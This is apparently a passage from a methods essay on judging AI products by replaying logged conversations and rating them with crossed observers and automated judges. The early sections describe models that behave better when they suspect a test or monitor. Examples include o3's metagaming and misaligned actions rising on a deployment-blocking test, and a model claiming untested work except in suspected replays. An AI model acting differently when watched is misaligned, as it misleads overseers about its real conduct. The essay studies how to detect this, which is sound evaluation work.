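The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues review experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that awareness can affect compliance with harmful requests. However, Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study in which adding remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models'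 answers.

Williams and colleagues had monitors rate how much GPT-5.2's remarks about being evaluated influenced its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in tests of scheming and below 0.001 in both production and the replay. The averages include the many conversations without any such remark, so the two low averages mostly reflect how rare the remarks are in ordinary traffic.

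Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes a test in which high scores would stop a model from being deployed. Between an earlier stage of training and release, o3's metagaming on this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and its misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

A model can metagame without thinking it is in a test. In real use, it might follow an instruction because a monitor could catch it if it didn't. OpenAI found confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched might behave worse when it thinks nobody is keeping records. Conversations that leave no record can't be replayed, so a replay can't show what happens in them, even if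 the model takes the replay for real use.

### The effect on crossed ratings

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a replay, every observer will rate the same good behaviour highly. As with missing context, neither their agreement nor the variance components will reveal the error.

The size of the distortion in one context is

distortion = (share suspected in the replay − share suspected in real use) × (score when suspicious − score otherwise)

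The distortion is zero if the model suspects that 5% of conversations are replays in both replay and real use, and suspects the same sorts of conversation in each, however much suspicion changes its behaviour. There is also no distortion if suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, even if it easily recognises the replay.

Suppose the support product scores 7.0 for candour in real use and the coding product 5.5, and that either would score 8.5 if the model thought it was being tested. For simplicity, say the model never suspects a test in real use. In the replay, it recognises 10% of the support chats and 50% of the coding sessions, where the simulated tools are less convincing:

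| | Support | Coding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Distortion | 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 0.50 × 3.0 = 1.5 | |
| Replay | 7.15 | 7.0 | 0.15 |

The replay shows only a tenth of the real difference, so a manager would probably conclude that the two products are about equally candid and that B, who had complained about the coding product, is a harsh judge.

Uneven detection can also make equally candid products look different. If both products really score 7.0, the same detection rates give 7.15 for support and 7.75 for coding. The coding product would look 0.6 points more candid, and every observer could confirm this false difference.

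Comparisons between observers are more reliable, since all the observers rate the same responses, but they can still miss real disagreements. Suppose observer B differs from the others mainly because B notices when the model claims to have run tests it never ran. If the model runs its tests whenever it identifies a session as a likely replay, B has nothing to object to, and the disagreement disappears until the observers return to real sessions.

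Re-rating avoids the problem because the model wrote the logged responses before anyone decided to replay them.

### Checks before trusting a replay

The most direct check is to have observers rate logged and regenerated responses from the same model without knowing which are which. This measures behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether the model's output mentions a replay. But a difference in ratings could come from an ordinary fault in the replay, such as a missing file, rather than from the model detecting the replay. The two effects could also cancel out if the fault lowers the ratings by as much as good behaviour under suspicion raises them.

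The researcher can also give the logged and regenerated conversations to a fresh copy of the model and ask which come from an evaluation. The researcher has to store the responses first, because asking earlier would change them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of conversations labelled as evaluations, the researcher needs about 430 conversations of each kind in each context, according to the standard approximation. With only 100, the researcher would miss such a rise about three times in four.

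Both checks test the model that wrote the logs. A newer model may be better at recognising replays, as the *EvalDetectBench* scores suggest.

Li and colleagues recommend using conversation prefixes from the same model family as the model under test, or from one whose conversations seem about equally test-like. This is easy for a company replacing one of its own models with the next version, but not for a company changing suppliers.

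The company can also replay only opening messages, which contain no earlier assistant turns for the model to recognise. This leaves out everything later in the conversation, where agents do most of their work. After release, the company can replay the new model's own logs, but that is too late to inform the decision to release it.

Rewriting the old turns in the new model's style could make the model less likely to report that they were inserted, without making its behaviour more realistic. Wang and colleagues found that a model reported fewer insertions when the inserted text imitated its own responses. In their other experiments, changes of style had little consistent effect on whether the model went along with the inserted text. Rewriting could also remove the detail that the user's next message was answering.

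A researcher who reads conversations in an ordinary viewer would miss clues to a replay such as the hidden tags. It is safer to compare the model's full inputs in production and in the replay, including tool definitions, dates and formatting, and to account for every difference. When the model's output cites a clue as a reason to suspect a replay, the researcher can remove that clue and test again. This finds only the clues that the output mentions, and such remarks may become less frequent just because the remaining clues go unmentioned.

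The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, similarly compares how often the Beam model mentioned being evaluated when given safety tests and when given real WildChat prompts. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Reflection warns that a lack of such remarks does not show that the model is unaware of being evaluated.

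In separate audits, Reflection discarded the runs that a judge rated as evaluation-aware. This makes sense for an invented scenario but can bias the sample in a replay, because models also show evaluation awareness in some real conversations. Discarding those runs would remove mostly schoolwork, informal tests of the model and harmful requests, and perhaps more from one context than from another. It is better to keep them, flag them, and compare how often they occur in the replay and in the logs.

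## Collecting ratings from every observer

Once the responses are stored, the researcher must decide who rates them, what each observer reads and in what order. These choices affect how much the observers disagree, even though they all rate the same responses.

### Who can rate a replay

The original users know what they wanted and whether the answer worked, which the log may not show. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of people, a language model played the user, with a full description of the need, and rated the result. Two people and a separate automated judge also rated it from outside the conversation. The simulated user's ratings separated successes from failures better than the outside ratings did. Real users seldom have such a complete statement of what they want, so their advantage over outside raters may be smaller.

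Outsiders do especially badly at judging feelings. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers reported in their own posts with labels from other people and from language models. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0 to 0.45.

Users' own ratings have problems too. One participant in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, tried weeks later to reproduce their ratings of their own conversation. On the yes-or-no questions they matched 80.5% of their earlier answers, not much above the 73.4% they averaged on six other conversations. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were much more lenient in their scores than in interviews about the same experience, so a user's score may not be comparable to an auditor's.

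Researchers may also be unable to find the users. The logs of Williams and colleagues, for example, are de-identified, so nobody working from them could invite a user back. A company that wants users' ratings would have to collect them during the original interaction, or ask in advance for permission to contact users later.

Privacy rules also prevent outside auditors from reading the logs. Auditors can instead rate responses to public prompts alongside the company's reviewers. Or an auditor can write instructions for an automated judge, and the company can run the judge on its private logs and return the scores. The auditor then has to trust that the judge followed the instructions, unless the company releases a few conversations for the auditor to check.

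Automated judges can rate everything, but Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, advise treating each one as a single rater and not as the truth. In their own study, people read 200 logged conversations about films and rated 18 qualities. With about five raters per conversation, the average rating had a reliability of 0.69 for both accuracy and satisfaction, but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness. Many of the 18 ratings were also correlated, as if the readers had formed one overall impression. A researcher probably learns more by asking outsiders about two or three qualities than about eighteen.

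### The same information, or what each observer had in deployment

If every observer reads the same material, the remaining disagreement comes from how they judge it. Giving each observer only what they had in deployment adds disagreement that comes from differences in what they know, so the ratings reproduce the disagreement the company will see in practice.

The researcher can measure both. Suppose observer A normally reads only the agent's closing summary of a coding session, while observer B reads the whole session, including the test results:

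| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has what they had in deployment | 7.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Both read the whole session | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

A doesn't see the test results, and showing them to A would remove 1.5 of the 3.5 points. The other 2 points come from a difference in judgment.

A has to rate the summaries before seeing the test results, because people can't forget the results once they have read them. *PersonaCUABench* uses a similar order for tasks in which the agent acts on a website. The annotators first rate the outcome from the dialogue, the final answer and the open tabs, then rate it again using a saved record of what changed on the site. However, people may stick close to their first rating. Giving a comparable group the full material from the start would show how much this matters.

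Sometimes the researcher can write down what the user knew and give it to every observer. In a pilot for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine people played users who had asked an ambiguous question. Each received the context the user "had in mind" but had not stated, then read the logged conversation. In a replay of real deployment logs, observers might receive a note that the customer's refund never arrived.

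### Hiding the source and sharing a scale

Observers who know which model wrote a response may rate the model's reputation instead of the response. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), researchers showed people 175 pairs of conversations, hid which model and experimental condition each came from, and randomised the order within each pair. In a replay, the researcher should remove the labels for logged and regenerated responses and hide the ratings other observers gave them. The researcher can't always hide which product the responses came from, because observers can recognise a coding session, for example, from its content.

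The same study shows how much raters can disagree because they use the scale differently. Two people agreed on 47.4% of pairs, and people agreed with the automated judges on 59.0%. People answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings, compared with 7.4% for one judge and 0.6% for the other. Without these ties, agreement rose to 65.1% between people and 76.3% between people and judges.

A statistical model can separate an observer's severity from the quality of what they rate. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. For each step up the scale from a score *c*,

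log(chance of *c* + 1 ÷ chance of *c*) = item quality − observer severity − criterion difficulty − threshold for that step

Suppose an item has quality 1.5 and the last two terms are zero. An observer with severity 0.5 is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one, while an observer with severity 1.5 is equally likely to give either. The thresholds allow for steps of unequal size, since moving from 9 to 10 may require a larger increase in quality than moving from 5 to 6.

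Adjusting for severity assumes everyone is rating the same quality. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found systematic differences between language models and people on a scale developed with human ratings, and warns that a scale that is valid for people may not be valid for models.

Correlations don't show how much raters differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, every judge's scores correlated with human scores at .47 to .56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 essays with known human scores was enough to remove most of the error that calibration can correct.

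Training the observers to use the scale the same way would remove some of the disagreement that the replay is meant to measure. The researcher should have them rate by their own standards before introducing shared guidelines and worked examples.

### The order of the items

Observers' ratings may depend on what they have just rated. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (October 2026), Li and Ding tested this with three automated judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each judge read the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, in a new random order each time, and accepted or rejected every proposal. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. After Li and Ding adjusted for each proposal's quality, all three judges were more likely to accept a proposal after a rejection than after an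 acceptance. Claude's decisions also depended on the two ratings before the last one.

Being first in a batch can matter even more. Li and Ding used the values fitted to Claude to calculate that, in a batch of six equally good items, it would accept the first item 91% of the time and the second 42% of the time.

If every observer reads the items in the same order, an order effect looks like a difference between items. If the support chats always come first, the order effect also looks like a difference between contexts. An automated judge can rate each item in a separate call so that earlier items don't affect later ratings, but the researcher then pays to send the instructions with every call. People remember what they have read, so each person needs their own random order with the contexts mixed.

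Ordinary shuffling is usually good enough. A Williams square is a more careful arrangement that puts every item in every position equally often and directly after every other item equally often. In simulations with six items, it improved the chance of picking the best one by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge like Claude, and not at all for a judge like Gemini.

Even with shuffling, two groups with the same average quality can have different acceptance rates. In Li and Ding's model, the chance of acceptance follows an S-shaped curve, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−quality)), before any order effects. Suppose every support chat has quality 1, while half the coding sessions have quality −1 and half have quality 3. Both groups average 1, but the judge would accept 73% of the support chats and 61% of the coding sessions.

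More ratings only make this difference look more certain. Li and Ding simulated two groups with equal average quality but unequal spread. A test that should give a false alarm in 5% of runs gave one in 18.1% of runs with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. A model that estimated each item's quality kept the false alarm rate between 3.8% and 5.5%. The plain average is still right for some questions, though. For a manager who wants to know how many answers are acceptable, the 61% is the right figure.

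### A completed crossed study

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues ran a crossed study in which the observers were models. They took real coding-agent sessions written by six models and had six models judge them, which gave a 6×6 table with about 50 samples in each cell, or roughly 1,800 in all. The judges answered two questions about whether a session seemed to be a test, and the score was the average of the two answers. The scores varied for these reasons:

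| Source | Share of variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 27.08% | Some judges suspect a test more readily than others |
| Generating model | 11.25% | Some models' sessions seem more test-like to the judges in general |
| Judge and generating model together | 3.21% | Some judges are especially suspicious of particular models' sessions |
| Residual | 58.47% | Everything else |

Judges were crossed with generating models, since every judge read sessions from every model. Sessions were nested within models, because each was originally generated by only one model. Users' tasks were nested in the same way, so the 11.25% includes any difference in what people asked the six models to do.

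The analysis had no term for the individual session, so the residual combines differences between sessions, a judge's reaction to one particular session, and chance. The 3.21% shows only that the judges' averages over about 50 sessions followed a similar pattern from model to model. The judges could still have disagreed a lot about single sessions. Messing's much larger interaction of 43.9% was between judges and individual items.

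These percentages don't apply to ratings of misbehaviour, because a judge that readily suspects tests may be lenient about dishonesty. The shares also depend on how varied the items are. If the residual variance in this table doubled and nothing else changed, the judges' share would fall from 27% to 17%, although the judges would differ as much as before. In the study's regeneration test, the judges' share fell to 9.77% when the judging models had rewritten nine messages.

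*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026; not the Zhu of *CyclicJudge*) shows the same dependence for a common reliability statistic. In simulations of a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

Rare misbehaviour is an extreme case. If it occurs in 20 of 100,000 responses, a sample of 50 has about a 1% chance of including any of it. Nearly all the variation in the observers' ratings of that sample would come from false alarms.

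Li and colleagues estimate that the 6×6 table cost $213 at list prices, or about 12 cents per session judged, but the estimate counts one question per session and the table used two. Müller and colleagues paid people £3.75 to rate ten short conversations. At that rate, the earlier example of 300 responses and four observers would cost £450. Paying qualified programmers to rate long coding sessions would cost far more.

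### Spending a fixed number of ratings

Suppose the researcher can afford four ratings per prompt. All four observers could rate one response, or each could rate a different response to the same prompt. The earlier example had variance components of 0.20 for the prompt, 0.10 for the response and 0.40 for the residual. If the residuals are independent, the reliability of a prompt's average score (the share of its variance that reflects real differences between prompts) is

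- one response for everyone: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.40/4) = 0.50
- a different response for each observer: 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.10/4 + 0.40/4) = 0.615

The second plan does better because it averages out luck in the responses as well as noise in the ratings. But it is the wrong plan for finding out why observers disagree, because it confounds each observer's harshness with luck in the response they received. It also requires regenerating responses.

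*CyclicJudge*, by Zhu and colleagues, develops the second plan for scoring AI models. It gives the first response to the first judge, the second response to the second judge and so on, returning to the first judge after the last. Leaving aside differences between questions, let R, J and E be the response, judge and residual components, *K* the number of judges and *N* the total number of ratings. The variance of a model's average score is then

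- every judge rates every response: (*K*R + E) ÷ *N*
- a randomly chosen judge rates each response: (R + J + E) ÷ *N*
- the judges take turns: (R + E) ÷ *N*

For a fixed number of ratings, having every judge rate every response covers few responses. Choosing judges at random covers more, but the lenient judges may happen to get more than their share. Rotation also covers more responses and gives each judge an equal share, so differences in average leniency cancel. With five judges and the earlier components for GPT-5.2's answers (0.08, 0.34 and 0.56), the numerators are 0.96 when every judge rates every response, 0.98 with random choice and 0.64 with rotation. Rotation therefore reduces this part of the variance by about a third without requiring more ratings.

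To test this, Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 samples from ratings in which all five judges had scored everything. They counted how often each plan put a different model first from the one the full data put first. With five ratings per MT-Bench question, the results were:

| Plan | Different winner |
|---|---|
| One judge rates everything | 51.3% |
| Random judge for each response | 32.8% |
| All five judges rate each response | 27.2% |
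| Judges take turns | 20.0% |

With 50 ratings per question, rotation gave a different winner only 0.2% of the time, while a single judge still did so about half the time. On MindEval, the mental-health benchmark, all three plans with several judges found the same winner every time, so rotation had no advantage there.

Rotation cancels only each judge's average leniency. A judge who is unusually harsh about certain questions still adds noise. The items need shuffling first so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic.

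### Partly crossed plans and linking items

As a compromise between full crossing and rotation, the researcher can have every observer rate a shared set of items, called linking items, and divide the rest among them. With four observers and 100 responses, all four might rate the same 20, and each might then rate a different 20 of the remaining 80. Each observer would rate 40 responses instead of 100, reducing the total from 400 ratings to 160.

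Sharing only 20 responses makes the comparison of observers less precise. With a residual variance of 0.40, the standard error of the difference between A and B is √(2 × 0.40 ÷ 20) = 0.20, compared with 0.09 if both rate all 100. The shared responses must come from both contexts, because B may agree with A about support but not about code. With ten from each, the standard error within a context is 0.28, which is small enough to detect B's two-point difference on coding but too large to detect a half-point difference reliably.

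In *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove studied partly crossed plans, in which each rater rates only some of the cases, for the Dutch justice ministry. Officers there assess young suspects, and each assessment usually takes several working days, so it was not feasible for every officer to assess every suspect. In simulations with 384 ratings, between 83% and 99% of the possible rater-case pairings had no rating, yet the reliability estimates had almost no bias. Teams of two or four raters per case gave slightly more precise estimates than teams of eight, and whether the teams overlapped made little difference.

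Those results concern how well officers agree in general. Overlap matters much more for comparing named observers. If A and C rate one set of items while B and D rate another, A and B have no shared items on which to compare them. Random assignment of items would still allow a comparison of their average ratings, but a noisier one.

Linking items can also show whether an automated judge has changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared successive versions of the same judges and found that their scores shifted by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

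### Bias toward one system

A formula in *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows why more items can't remove an observer's bias toward one system. With *n* items, *k* judges and one run of each, the error variance in comparing systems is

(system-by-item ÷ *n*) + (system-by-judge ÷ *k*) + (remaining variance ÷ *nk*)

The middle term doesn't contain *n*, so with a single judge and unlimited items, reliability can't exceed

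system variance ÷ (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

On MT-Bench, this limit was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 for the six current models among them.

Adding judges helps if their biases differ. When one of five judges gives a model from its own maker an extra half point, the panel's average rises by 0.1. If three of the five come from that maker and share the preference, the average rises by 0.3.

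Changing the question can help more. When judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986, although that test had only 11 systems. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so each pair needs to be shown in both orders. Comparing pairs works for two models answering the same prompt, but it is much less useful between the support and coding products, because a refund explanation and a bug fix answer different requests, so asking which is better has no clear meaning.
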